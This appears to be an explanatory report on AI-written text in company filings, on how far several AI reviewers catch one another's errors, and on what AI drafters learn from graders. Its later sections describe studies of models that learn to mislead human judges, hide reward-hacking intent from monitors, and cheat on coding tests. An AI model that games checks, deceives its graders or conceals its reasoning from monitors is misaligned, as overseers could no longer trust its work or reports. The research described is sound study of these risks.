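Press releases contain much more detectable AI text than filings do. By September 2024, the share was 23.8 percent on Newswire and 16.5 percent on PRNewswire, which tends to serve larger companies. After subtracting the usual overestimate, the figures would be about 21 and 13 percent. For company disclosures such as earnings calls and SEC filings, CommPRO's *How Disclosure Language Influences Retail Investor Attention* estimates the share at up to 4.5 percent of new text in 2024. That estimate covers earnings press releases, the prepared part of earnings calls, risk factors, MD&As and the filings that companies make before going public.

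The difference isn't surprising, since lawyers review 10-Ks to avoid lawsuits over misleading sentences and may edit out the traces of AI. Companies also reuse much of last year's report, and the 4.5 percent applies only to the text they added. If 4,000 words of Harrow's 10,000-word MD&A are new, 4.5 percent of them is 180 words, or about one paragraph. This average could mean that nearly every company had AI write a paragraph, or that most wrote everything themselves and a few had AI write whole sections.

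Smaller and younger companies seem to use AI more. In job advertisements from small employers, Liang and colleagues found that the share of AI text was 14.1 percent for companies founded after 2015 and 4 percent for those founded before 1980. *The Influence of AI-Like Text on Responses To Disclosure* (Irons, 2025) found a similar pattern in company disclosures. Smaller and younger companies have fewer staff to write reports and often fewer analysts to question what they report.

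Companies' own accounts suggest wider use than the detectors do. Maurer reports that 28 percent of those surveyed at an April 2025 event for finance executives said they used generative AI to help prepare external reports such as 10-Ks, and another 16 percent said they used it extensively. CommPRO reports that a National Investor Relations Institute survey that year found that nearly 60 percent of investor relations staff used AI in their work. These figures are consistent with the 4.5 percent, because a manager who asks AI to shorten one paragraph counts as a user, as does one who rewrites an AI draft so thoroughly that no detector would flag it.

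Surveys can also miss some AI use. Chiu (2025) notes in *Using generative artificial intelligence in corporate narrative reporting* that employees reportedly use AI for their tasks even when their company hasn't officially adopted it. Harrow's finance chief could truthfully answer that the company doesn't use AI for its 10-K while a junior accountant pastes paragraphs of it into a chatbot.

Companies that talk about AI drafting mostly emphasise speed. ON Semiconductor told Maurer that AI had helped cut the time between closing its books and reporting its results from ten days to about eight, and that it was aiming for six. In early 2025, the head of Goldman Sachs said AI could, in a few minutes, complete 95 percent of the filing a company makes before going public. His comment isn't evidence of how much AI-written text companies had filed. But the detection studies stop in 2024, and AI has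 become much better at this kind of writing since then, so 4.5 percent is probably well below the current figure.

### Scoring filings with AI

Another approach is to ask AI models whether a filing seems written for software. In *The Risks of Algorithm-Written MD&As*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Keren Bar-Hava of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem describes a test in which ChatGPT and Gemini scored 80 MD&As from 20 large US companies, covering 2021 to 2024. The models gave each one an "AI Orientation Score" from 0 to 5, with higher scores for features such as structured formatting, keywords and an impersonal tone. They also gave a 0 to 5 score for signs of manipulation, such as vague promises or upbeat language despite poor results.

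The orientation scores rose steadily, and companies with weak finances had higher manipulation scores. By 2024 more than 60 percent of companies scored high on both. These results are only suggestive, because twenty companies is a small sample. Clear formatting also helps people, so a rising orientation score doesn't show that anyone was writing for software. The link with weak finances is partly built into the scoring, because a company needs poor results before the models can raise its score for being upbeat about them. ChatGPT and Gemini largely agreed, but they had the same instructions and could both be wrong.

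### What investors learn from AI-written text

Whether AI wrote a sentence matters less to investors than whether the sentence tells them anything. Two studies of this reached opposite conclusions.

*When AI writes risk*, from the Spanish business school Esade, describes research on risk factors, the part of a 10-K that lists what could go wrong. Giulia Redigolo of Esade and Niccolò Marcarini of Cattolica University in Milan analysed more than 5 million sentences that US companies filed between 2019 and 2024. The number of sentences classified as AI-generated rose 38 percent after ChatGPT's launch. Sections with more AI text were shorter and easier to read, but also more standardised, more repetitive from year to year and less specific to the company. When a filing contained more AI text, the company's shares tended to trade less in the minutes after its release, and their price tended to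 move less and adjust more slowly to the news.

*More Than Human* studied earnings calls from 2015 to 2024 and found nearly the reverse. More AI text was associated with larger market reactions to earnings releases, smaller gaps between buying and selling prices, and more accurate analyst forecasts. The benefits were greater when the chief executive's own style was unclear or inconsistent in tone. Managers with stronger reasons to mislead investors used less AI text, so the study found no sign that AI was helping them do it.

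The type of document could explain much of this. An earnings call presents new figures, and a muddled chief executive can make good ones hard to follow. If AI tidies up the explanation, investors understand them better. Risk-factor sections have few figures and a lot of legal language. Their most valuable part is often an awkward detail that no other company reports, and a model may remove it when smoothing the text. Liang and colleagues suggest that generic language could even suit companies that want to withhold sensitive information.

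But a third study makes it harder to explain everything by the type of document. Irons also studied earnings calls, using two commercial detectors. After OpenAI released GPT-4 in early 2023, AI-like text became more common in executives' prepared remarks but not in their answers to questions. This difference is a useful check on the detectors, because executives can't easily have AI write an answer while an analyst is waiting. AI-like text in disclosures was more positive, less uncertain and more focused on the future than other text. Share prices were less closely related to its tone than to the tone of other text, so Irons concluded that AI-like text may weaken investors' reactions.

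The two findings on calls could both be right, because the studies measured different things. *More Than Human* measured how strongly the market reacted to earnings, while Irons measured how it reacted to tone. Investors may understand Harrow's figures better after a well-drafted presentation and still ignore its positive tone, because they know that AI produces the same tone for every company. Both studies also found that AI text is more positive, which makes it harder to tell whether companies write for software. A filing could now lose its negative words just because an AI drafter tends to use positive ones.

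A weak market reaction to a 10-K isn't always a bad sign. Companies usually announce their results before or around the time they file. If Harrow explains the lost customer properly on its earnings call, investors will have little left to learn from the filing, and the price will barely move when it comes out. So AI could be making a company's calls more informative while making its filings seem less so. Nobody seems to have tested this, but a study could do so by following the calls and filings of the same companies.

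The direction of cause is also uncertain. A company with nothing new to report has the most reason to let AI update its risk factors, so uneventful years could lead to AI text rather than the reverse. *More Than Human* tried to address this problem with instrumental variables, a method that uses a factor that affects how much AI a company uses but has no other effect on how investors respond. The results suggest that AI text did make calls more informative, but data alone can't fully confirm that the factor has no other effect.

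Timing and detection errors complicate the findings on both sides. ChatGPT appeared near the end of both study periods, and few companies can have used AI to write much before then. Any sentences that a detector flagged in 2019 were probably written by people in a smooth, standard style. A 38 percent rise means 138 flagged sentences after the launch for every 100 before it. If the detector kept making the same mistakes, about 100 of those 138, or 72 percent, were also the kind of sentence it used to flag when people wrote them. Part of what the Esade study attributes to AI may therefore reflect the older problem that investors learn little from boilerplate. In calls, the same error could make well-rehearsed human remarks look AI-written, which would make AI look better than it is.

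The finding about managers with reasons to mislead has a similar weakness. These managers may have used less AI because they wanted to choose every word themselves, or they may have edited the AI's drafts more carefully, leaving less for a detector to find.

For annual reports, the Esade study is more relevant, since it examined part of the 10-K itself. It found that AI made the risk factors shorter, which is a benefit because the SEC has complained that annual reports can be far too long, as Bloomberg Government noted. More AI text didn't clearly make share prices less accurate overall, but it was associated with more trading by individual investors, who often have no other source to compare the filing with. Esade warns that they are more likely to take a polished document at face value than professional investors, who can look elsewhere.

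Redigolo, who also discusses the research in Esade's *From progress to loss*, suggests that companies ask whether their risks changed more than the text did. Harrow's report from last year probably warned that "the loss of a major customer could harm our results". An AI drafter that starts from that report may improve the grammar and keep the warning. The new version would be easy to read and consistent with the previous year, but it would present the loss as a possibility when Harrow has already lost the customer.

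## Whether several AI reviewers catch one another's errors

Three AI reviewers, used by Harrow, its auditor and an investor, may check the drafter's outdated warning that losing a major customer "could harm our results". If each reviewer misses one misleading sentence in ten, and they err independently, all three will miss only one in a thousand. If they all err on the same sentences, they will miss one in ten, no better than a single reviewer. The actual rate depends on what the reviewers have in common.

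### A search for debt covenants

The most direct evidence comes from *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* (Gun, 2026), in which four AI models searched annual reports for debt covenants, the conditions a lender attaches to a loan. For example, Harrow's bank might require the company to keep its debt below four times its yearly earnings before interest, tax and depreciation. Crossing that threshold would give the bank more power over Harrow. If Harrow owes $40 million and the lost customer cuts those earnings from $12 million to $9 million, its ratio rises from 3.3 to 4.4. Investors would want to know the threshold, but a company may state it only in the loan agreement, attached to the 10-K as an exhibit.

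The sample was 15,600 filings from 2000 to 2025. The four models came from three developers, and anyone can download them. Keyword rules first picked out the passages most likely to mention covenants, typically about 12 percent of a document. All four models then read these passages with the same instructions, and automatic checks determined which answers counted.

Without running the models again, Gun then changed the rule on whether thresholds found in exhibits counted. When only the body of the 10-K counted, each model flagged 20 to 22 percent of filings. Counting exhibits raised each model's rate by 2.6 to 3.0 percentage points. But the share of filings on which any two models disagreed, about 5 to 6 percent, changed by at most 0.30 percentage points. In 310 filings, all four models' answers changed from "no" to "yes".

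The rule also changed the measured size of a historical trend. Between 2000–2006 and 2020–2025, the share of filings with a threshold rose by about 13 percentage points if only the body counted, and by less than 8 if exhibits counted too. The models agreed with one another about the trend under both rules, so their agreement was not evidence for either rule.

### Why a shared error cancels

Gun explains this by splitting each model's answer into the truth, an error that all the models share, and an error of its own. For two reviewers, A and B:

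A's answer = truth + shared error + A's own error

B's answer = truth + shared error + B's own error

A's answer − B's answer = A's own error − B's own error

The last line no longer contains the truth or the shared error. Suppose two reviewers extract total debt, in millions of dollars, from three filings, and both read only the body of each 10-K. The second company mentions a $20 million loan only in an exhibit.

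| Filing | Truth | Shared error | A's own error | B's own error | A's answer | B's answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Second | 80 | −20 | 0 | 0 | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Third | 50 | 0 | 0 | +5 | 50 | 55 | 5 |

If only disagreements go to a person, that person corrects the $5 million error in the third filing but never opens the second, where the error is four times as large. The reviewers agree on the second filing just as they do on the first, so their answers alone can't distinguish the two. The same holds for yes-or-no questions, where an error flips the answer instead of adding to it, because two answers that are both flipped still match.

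More sophisticated statistics can't solve this problem, because they use the same answers. Gun tried a standard method that estimates each model's accuracy from the pattern of agreement. When all four models had found no threshold, the method estimated a less than 1 in 10,000 chance that the filing contained one.

### What all four models missed

The true figure was about 1 in 20. Gun had two stronger models, from Anthropic and OpenAI, read 420 of the filings in full, then settled the cases where they disagreed. The stronger models found a threshold in 138 of the 140 filings that all four original models had flagged, and in 16 of the 220 that none had flagged. After weighting the sample and adding 50 misses exposed by a separate test, the estimate was 5.2 percent, with a 95 percent interval of 2.5 to 9.2 percent. About one in eight of the filings that stated a threshold were missed by all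 four original models.

All 16 misses came from rules that the models shared. In five, the keyword rules had left out the relevant passage. In eight, the instructions didn't ask the models to record that kind of covenant as a threshold. In two, the covenant stated the threshold as a formula, but the automatic checks accepted only numbers. In the last, all four models found the threshold, but the sentence ran across a page break and each model left the page number out of its quotation. The software therefore couldn't match the quotations to the filing and rejected all four correct answers.

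If people read only the filings on which the models disagreed, they would accept about 89 percent of the filings unread, including every one of these misses. They therefore also need to read some of the filings on which the models agree, and the rules on auditors' work should set how many.

The 5 percent figure depends on what counts as a threshold, and falls to about 1 percent if only plain tests that a borrower must meet at regular dates are counted. The two readers were also AI models, so they may have made the same mistakes. As a partial check, Gun labelled 30 clauses without seeing the readers' answers, agreed with them on 24, was undecided on four and disagreed on two.

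Some shared rules do show up as disagreement between the models. One automatic check discarded any threshold that a model had attributed to something other than debt, such as bank capital rules. Turning this check off reduced disagreement by 1.7 to 2.9 points, because the models made these attributions separately and often differently. Even so, in 56 filings all four models wrongly attributed a real debt covenant to something else. The 50 extra misses came from those filings.

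### Same model, different settings

In a companion paper, *From Prompt to Variable* (2026), Gun shows how far the settings around a model can determine the result. The same four models looked for economic shocks that had affected each company, such as the 2008 financial crisis or COVID-19. For one model, the share of 8,987 filings with a shock depended on which sections counted and whether events outside a fixed list counted:

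| Sections counted | Listed events only | Other events too |
|---|---|---|
| Risk factors | 33.7% | 69.0% |
| Business description, risk factors and MD&A | 45.6% | 89.4% |

The model's stored answers were the same in all four cases. Under the narrowest rules, companies with a shock were about 3 points less likely to show signs of trouble with their lenders. Under the broadest, they were about 5 points more likely to. Two auditors who buy the same model can therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same companies if they apply different rules. If auditors buy different models but copy each other's settings, they may agree only because of those settings.

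A technical failure can also look like a clean result. If an auditor's software recorded the failure as "nothing found", the auditor would count an unchecked filing as checked. In Gun's original set-up, one bad quotation caused the software to reject a model's entire response. For the chipmaker Skyworks Solutions, four of 32 quotations about risk factors failed, so the software also threw out a shock that the model had quoted correctly. This rule removed more than a fifth of the risk-factor sections from the set that all four models had completed.

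### How alike models' own errors are

Gun's models shared their passages and instructions, but models also tend to make similar mistakes for other reasons. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent expected by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different developers. More accurate reviewers will make fewer mistakes, but a second reviewer may catch a smaller share of them.

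Voting among AI reviewers is less useful when they make the same mistakes. On the test in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. For 98.4 percent of questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3 percent, below the best single model's 90.5 percent.

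Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated that k reviewers are worth about k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) independent votes if their errors have an average correlation of φ. Kohli had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the panel was worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 votes. When all nine agreed, they were right 91 percent of the time, whereas nine independent judges with the same accuracy would have been right more than 99.9 percent of the time.

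The answer key in that test was the majority view of 100 people, and people disagree about many of the sentences. Some of the shared "errors" may therefore be defensible readings that most models give, but that can't explain the results on questions with clear answers.

Estimates show the same pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three models from different companies, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between those of human forecasters. If Harrow's bad-debt estimate is too low, a second model's estimate may well be too low too.

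The benefit of using several models also depends on the form of the question. Picking the best answer from a group of models can't help if they are all wrong. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), which covers 67 models, reports that this almost never happened on a set of difficult science questions in multiple-choice form, but did happen when the models had to write their own answers. Reviewing a filing is more like writing an answer, so multiple-choice tests may make a panel of AI reviewers look safer than it is.

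Buying models from different developers seems an obvious remedy. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show why it may achieve little. If two reviewers accept a share p₁ and p₂ of false claims, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the share that both accept is:

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose two AI reviewers each accept 10 percent of false claims, and the correlation between their errors is 0.3. They will both accept 3.7 percent of false claims. Replacing one with a weaker reviewer that accepts 25 percent of false claims, but whose errors have a correlation of 0.1 with the other's, changes that share to 3.8 percent. The new reviewer's lower accuracy offsets the benefit of its greater independence.

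Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models from five families, using a simple classifier to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between them from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With a second type of classifier, that share rose slightly, from 8.4 to 8.9 percent. It ranged from 0.5 to 29 percent across individual pairs, so a buyer would learn more by testing two particular models together than by checking who made them.

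Gun found the same kind of overlap in filings. Twelve models from nine developers judged whether passages from 500 documents described a debt covenant that bound the company. A typical pair of models both disagreed with a stronger model's answer on the same document 5.5 times as often as they would have if their disagreements were independent. Hard documents and the stronger model's own mistakes explain some of this overlap.

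None of these tests used text that someone had revised to get past a reviewer. The more errors Harrow's reviewer and the investor's model share, the more likely it is that a paragraph Harrow has revised to get past the first will also get past the second.

### Whether models favour their own writing

An AI reviewer may also favor a filing that the same model wrote. At least in medicine, models from 2026 still prefer their own work. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answer 620 questions from doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without being told which model wrote which. Every model ranked its own answers higher than the other seven models ranked them, by an average of 1.22 places. Because this compares rankings of the same answers, a model wouldn't appear biased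 just because it wrote good ones.

The models may have preferred their own answers without recognising them, because a model with a preference for detail will tend to write detailed answers and also rank them highly. When Ansari and colleagues revealed which model had written each answer, the preference for their own answers weakened slightly. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) removed the effect of writing style by having ten models judge sets of story requirements chosen from a common list. Self-preference disappeared in blind judging, but the models gave higher scores to sets labelled as their own and lower scores to sets labelled as another model's, whether or not the labels were true.

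Some apparent self-preference is weak judgment. A model that can't solve a problem may approve its own wrong answer because it can't detect the error. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) allows for this by comparing how judges treat their own answers with how they treat those of similarly capable models. On a set of maths problems, measured self-preference fell by almost 99 percent. But on a general-knowledge test, most of the 11 models still showed a significant preference for their own answers.

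Using a different model from the same developer may not solve the problem. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites several studies in which judges favoured text from their own model family or from models that behave similarly. But *CAREBench* (2026), which tests how safely models respond to child-safety risks, found no strong sign that judges were lenient towards their own families.

For filings, a general preference for AI writing may matter more than a model's preference for its own text. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed 21,828 choices in which five older models compared an AI-written description of a product, film or research paper with a human-written one. Each model chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones in 77 to 95 percent of comparisons, whereas people chose them in 36 percent. The models' extra preference for their own text was about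 2 percentage points. That could be chance, though the test would often have missed a real effect smaller than about 3 points.

If AI reviewers of filings share a preference for AI-written prose, Harrow could raise its score by having any AI model polish its MD&A, without adding any facts. Nobody seems to have tested this on filings. A reviewer that looks for a specific contradiction should be less affected by the polish than one that grades overall quality.

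### What the filing leaves out

All of these errors concern text that a reviewer could in principle have judged correctly, but an omission may leave nothing in the text to detect. Suppose that Harrow writes that revenue fell 12 percent because of "delayed orders" and doesn't mention its lost customer. Another pump maker files the same text, but its orders really were delayed and nothing else happened. A reviewer that sees only the filings has no basis for treating them differently. Even a better model or a larger panel would have to either flag both, wrongly accusing an honest company, or pass both and miss Harrow's omission.

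A reviewer can still notice an omission if the filing contains a clue, such as an unexplained fall in revenue. Last year's filing might also help if it named a large customer that this year's doesn't mention. Otherwise, the reviewer needs a record from another source.

Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, studied which AI incidents companies leave out of their filings. They matched 307 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms involving AI, to 21 US-listed companies. The incidents dated from 2019 to 2026. They then searched each company's annual reports, quarterly reports and Form 8-Ks, which announce important events, from the 12 months after each incident.

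Only 4 of the 307 incidents (1.3 percent) could be identified in the filings. For another three, the company reported a related lawsuit or investigation without clearly describing the incident. A recheck moved one of those three into the first group, leaving the total at seven. Those seven mostly involved large financial effects or legal proceedings. The property company Zillow, for example, reported about $304 million in charges from closing its algorithm-driven business of buying and selling homes. A full reading of all the relevant filings for 40 of the other incidents found nothing the search had missed.

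For 278 incidents, the company had published filings with general language about the same type of technology or harm, but the language matched both in only 84 cases. An AI reviewer using a checklist to confirm that the company discusses AI risks would have passed many of these filings. Harrow's warning about losing a major customer would pass a similar checklist.

These figures don't show that companies broke the law. Many of the incidents were probably too small to matter to investors, and no general US rule required companies to report them. The database also relies on media coverage, so investors could have read about the incidents elsewhere. Four technology companies account for 238 of the 307 incidents. Excluding the five companies with the most incidents gave a similar result, with 92.5 percent of the remaining incidents having no specific or legal disclosure. The study is better evidence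 of how little filings reveal about particular events than of how often companies hide what they should disclose.

### When a second reviewer helps

A second reviewer is most useful when it doesn't share the first one's limits. Gun's two readers found what the four models had missed because they read whole filings and answered the research question directly. Adding more models to the original set-up helped much less. Gun ran two more on the same passages, and both also switched in 270 of the 310 filings where the first four had switched together.

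Adding a different model can help when the others share an error of judgment. In the 56 filings where the first four models had wrongly attributed a debt covenant to something else, one of the two added models had already counted 41 correctly. But no model could have found a threshold in a passage it didn't receive.

Asking reviewers about a claim and its opposite can expose some shared errors even when nobody knows the right answer. Gorbett and colleagues put the two statements to each model separately. For Harrow, these could be "the company still supplies its largest customer" and "the company no longer supplies its largest customer". If two reviewers accept both statements, they must share an error. After correcting for the models' tendency to say yes, this check exposed 30 to 78 percent of the false claims that two models had both accepted in their written answers, depending on the type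 of question. It can't expose the error when both reviewers accept only the false statement. Using more accurate readers was the best way to find the remaining shared errors.

A reviewer that disagrees with all the others may be wrong. In Gun's test with twelve models, the stronger model contradicted a unanimous verdict on 11 documents. It was wrong on seven and right on two, and the other two were unclear. Somebody has to recheck the document when reviewers disagree, so a more independent reviewer also creates more work.

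To catch an omission, the second reviewer needs evidence from outside the filing. Even a fairly weak model could see from the sales ledger that Harrow had lost a customer, because the orders stop. Harrow's auditor can ask for that ledger, but investors can't, so their software would have to look elsewhere, such as in an announcement by the competitor that won the contract.

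## What AI writers learn from a machine grader, and whether people can follow the result

A company that repeatedly runs its drafts through an AI reviewer can learn what the reviewer overlooks, and a model trained on a reviewer's scores can learn this without anyone intending it. Some of the evidence comes from filings and the rest from maths, reading and programming exercises, where researchers know the right answers.

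### Where a fact sits in a filing

Bradford Levy's students practice getting a better AI reading of a filing by changing its order but not its wording, and companies may try the same. Levy told Bloomberg Government that investors who use AI have to expect this and account for it in their prompts. Bloomberg Government said companies already draft filings with AI's weaknesses in mind but did not name them, so outsiders cannot check how common this is.

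Reordering can work because language models give more weight to text in some positions than in others. When a model produces an answer, it gives each earlier piece of text a weight, called attention. *Position Bias Correction is Insufficient for One-Pass Attention Sorting* (2026) describes research showing that text at the beginning and end of a long input gets more attention than its relevance justifies. Models therefore use facts in those places best and can miss facts in the middle. Search tools may add another bias. Many turn each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then look for the closest match to the question. Research cited in *Information Representation Fairness in Long-Document Embeddings* (2026) found that changes at the start of a text affect those numbers more than the same changes later on.

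Position affects recent models much less. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) gave models a question and 20 documents, only one of which contained the answer, and put that document in five positions. A small model's accuracy on English questions differed by 6.8 percentage points between the best and worst positions. For GPT-5.2 the difference was 2.1 points, or about ten of the 500 questions, which could be chance. In the multiple-choice tests, position had almost no effect on models that reason at length before answering.

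Some models are biased towards the beginning of a text and others towards the end, and the effect can be marginal in practical search systems, as *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) notes. If Harrow arranged its MD&A to suit one investor's software, the arrangement could backfire with another's.

Investors can also undo some of the bias by putting the same question to a model in several ways. Columbia Business School describes an experiment in which AI models chose the first option on a list 63 percent of the time, when an unbiased model would have chosen it half the time. When the researchers combined answers from several randomly varied prompts, the figure fell to almost exactly 50 percent. An investor could similarly have a model read Harrow's sections in several orders and compare the answers. Documents can also contain hidden instructions to AI readers,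 which is outright manipulation rather than a matter of layout.

### Finding a fact and using it

Length may be a bigger problem than order. Liu and Liu (2026), in *Reading Is Not Using*, tested whether a model that can find a fact in a filing also takes it into account. They wrote a specific piece of bad news for each of 12 US companies, such as a loan condition the company was close to breaking, and inserted it into a condensed version of the company's filing. They then lengthened the text from 2,000 to 128,000 tokens (very roughly 1,500 to 96,000 words) by adding unrelated accounting and legal material that changed nothing about the company.

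In the shortest version, the bad news raised the main model's probability of recommending a sale by 3.2 percentage points. In versions of 32,000 tokens or more, it had no more effect than an irrelevant paragraph. Yet when Liu and Liu asked about the bad news directly, the model found it for all 12 companies at every length. An investor could therefore get the right answer when asking whether Harrow has lost a major customer, but get advice that ignores the lost customer when asking whether to sell the shares.

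The main model was fairly small, and nobody would use it as a product, but better models had a milder form of the problem. A larger model's response fell from 10.5 to 3.4 points. A commercial model raised its estimate of the company's default risk by 6.1 points in the short version and 3.2 in the longest, though the 3.2-point rise was within the range that irrelevant paragraphs produced.

Liu and Liu also removed real disclosures from 20 complete annual reports. The larger model found the disclosure in all 20 when asked, but removing it from the full report did not change its judgment. In short excerpts, 16 clearly adverse disclosures had raised the probability of a sale by an average of 4.2 points.

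The experiment also tested length and position separately. In an 8,000-token document, moving the bad news from 1,000 to 5,500 tokens before the question had almost no effect on its influence. Lengthening the document to 32,000 tokens while keeping that distance at 1,000 reduced its influence. This suggests that Harrow's human and AI readers have a similar problem with a long report full of generic text, even if Harrow did not mean to bury anything.

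A short, structured restatement of the relevant facts just before the model made its judgment restored the lost influence, but more reasoning did not. At 128,000 tokens, the restatement raised the effect of the bad news to 8.5 points, and the model responded in the right direction for all 12 companies. But somebody has to know which facts to restate, and an investor who has never heard of Harrow's lost customer may not think to ask about customers.

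### Rewarding correct answers

In the cases so far, the company arranged the text and the model only read it. Training with a grader can also change how a model writes. In reinforcement learning, the model produces many answers, a grader scores them, and training makes the kinds of answers that score well more likely.

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) first trained a GPT-4-family model to solve primary-school maths problems, rewarding it only for correct final answers. The model got more problems right, but its solutions became longer, solved each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. People given 45 seconds per solution judged the correctness of these solutions more slowly and less accurately. They made nearly twice as many errors as with the less heavily trained model, according to OpenAI's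 *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024). Accuracy dropped most on problems the model often got wrong, where checking matters most.

Kirchner and colleagues then added a much weaker model as a checker. In each round of training, the checker first learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. The writer was then rewarded for solutions that the checker scored highly, which had to be correct in its "helpful" role and incorrect in its "sneaky" role. The next round's checker learned from both kinds of solution, so tricks that had fooled earlier checkers stopped working.

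Over the rounds, the helpful writer solved more problems, and people judged its solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, its solutions were as easy for people to judge as those from before the training. However, its accuracy improved only about half as much as it did with training on correct answers alone. The main human study had 75 judges, but the researchers excluded four who did no better than chance.

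As the rounds went on, the sneaky writer's mistakes became subtler and people caught fewer of them. This result comes from a flawed pilot study. Ten people saw the rounds in order over a month, so tiredness or practice could have affected the trend. Still, the same training produces both writers, and a company could use a method like this to train an AI drafter to mislead.

### When the checker is too much like the writer

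The method depended on the size gap between the two models. The main checker had about a thousandth of the writer's training compute. When the checker was ten times smaller than that, training became unstable and the solutions degenerated into nonsense. A checker as large as the writer led to solutions that were accurate but hard to read, and it did not become harder to fool in later rounds. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a writer can more easily predict the mistakes of a checker similar to itself, though they can't rule out poorly chosen settings as the cause. If that is right, using one model as both drafter and reviewer is a poor way for a company to produce text that people can check.

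The method also needs an answer key. Kirchner and colleagues tested another version in which the writer was rewarded only for convincing the checker, whether or not the answer was correct. They continued each round until fewer than a fifth of the writer's answers were right. After retraining on these answers, the checker generally took longer to fool, but a flawed pilot study found no clear improvement in how well people judged the solutions.

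That version most closely resembles a company tuning its drafter to an AI reviewer's score. Harrow could build a partial answer key from old filings, because it is now known which of its customers eventually paid, but there is no such key for whether "changes in customer demand" was a candid explanation.

Later work suggests that clarity need not reduce accuracy so much. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, had one model solve the problem and trained a second to rewrite the solution in a form that a weaker model could check, without changing the answer. The solver got 57 percent of test problems right, and 56.9 percent of the rewritten solutions were right. A single model trained in a similar way to the original got only 22.3 percent right. For Harrow, one model would work out why profit changed and another would write the explanation.

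Kim and Lee used small models and did not test the rewritten solutions on people. The rewriting model also keeps the first model's answer even when that answer is wrong, so Harrow could end up with a clear explanation of an incorrect bad-debt estimate.

### More convincing, but no more correct

Companies may try to solve the legibility problem by training drafters on people's approval instead. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested a common form of this training, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People are too slow to grade every answer, so RLHF usually trains the model with an automatic grader that imitates their ratings.

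In the first task, a model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers. Wen and colleagues tried two graders, one based on people's judgments of such arguments and one based on general chatbot ratings. The second task was programming. In a pilot, people had tested each program with only two or three simple inputs on average, so the automatic grader approved any program that passed the two simplest tests. Afterwards, 35 people judged the answers, with three minutes per answer, and ten students judged the programs, with ten minutes per program.

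| Task and grader | Rise in human approval | Wrong outputs people accepted before training | Wrong outputs people accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general chatbot ratings | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' correctness barely improved, but they became better at defending wrong answers, using cherry-picked or invented evidence and consistent arguments. Their programs became harder to read, so people relied more on their own tests, which wrong programs often passed. The judges spent slightly longer on the new programs than on the old ones, so laziness doesn't explain their mistakes. When Wen and colleagues trained models on correctness instead, the models gave more right answers, and their wrong answers misled people far less often.

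Both experiments are old, and Wen and colleagues used models with about 7 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. An auditor has more than ten minutes and can ask for records, but many individual investors spend no more than three minutes on an MD&A. A grader that checks only the simplest things is also realistic, because a basic AI reviewer may check only that the filing gives a reason for each large change in revenue.

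Newer experiments show that adding a monitor doesn't necessarily fix this. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) cites work by Baker and colleagues in which a monitor could detect cheating on programming tasks by reading a model's written reasoning. Once the monitor's verdict became part of the training reward, heavily trained models kept cheating but stopped revealing the intention in their reasoning. Vaid also cites a 2026 experiment that found similar concealment when training penalised only the final actions, and the concealment carried over to new tasks. An auditor therefore shouldn't take a drafter's stated reasons for a sentence as proof that it had no others.

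Most companies will buy an AI drafter instead of training one, but choosing between its drafts can have a similar effect to training, even if nobody means to deceive. Suppose an AI reviewer wrongly passes one misleading paragraph in ten, and a drafter produces 20 misleading versions of a paragraph. If the reviewer's errors on them are independent, there is an 88 percent chance that at least one gets through. The chance would be lower if the versions were much alike.

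### Learning from work that passed

A drafter can also change its behaviour because of examples it sees while working. Vaid studied this in 17 experiments with AI agents that wrote programs. Each program had to pass a set of tests, but one expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed. The instructions forbade agents to write code just to satisfy that test and told them to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task.

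Seven percent of the agents working alone cheated. Others worked in teams that shared a record of their teammates' code, with each piece labelled accepted or rejected. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work. Agents also cheated without an example to copy. When Vaid told lone agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that saw an empty record and were not told this.

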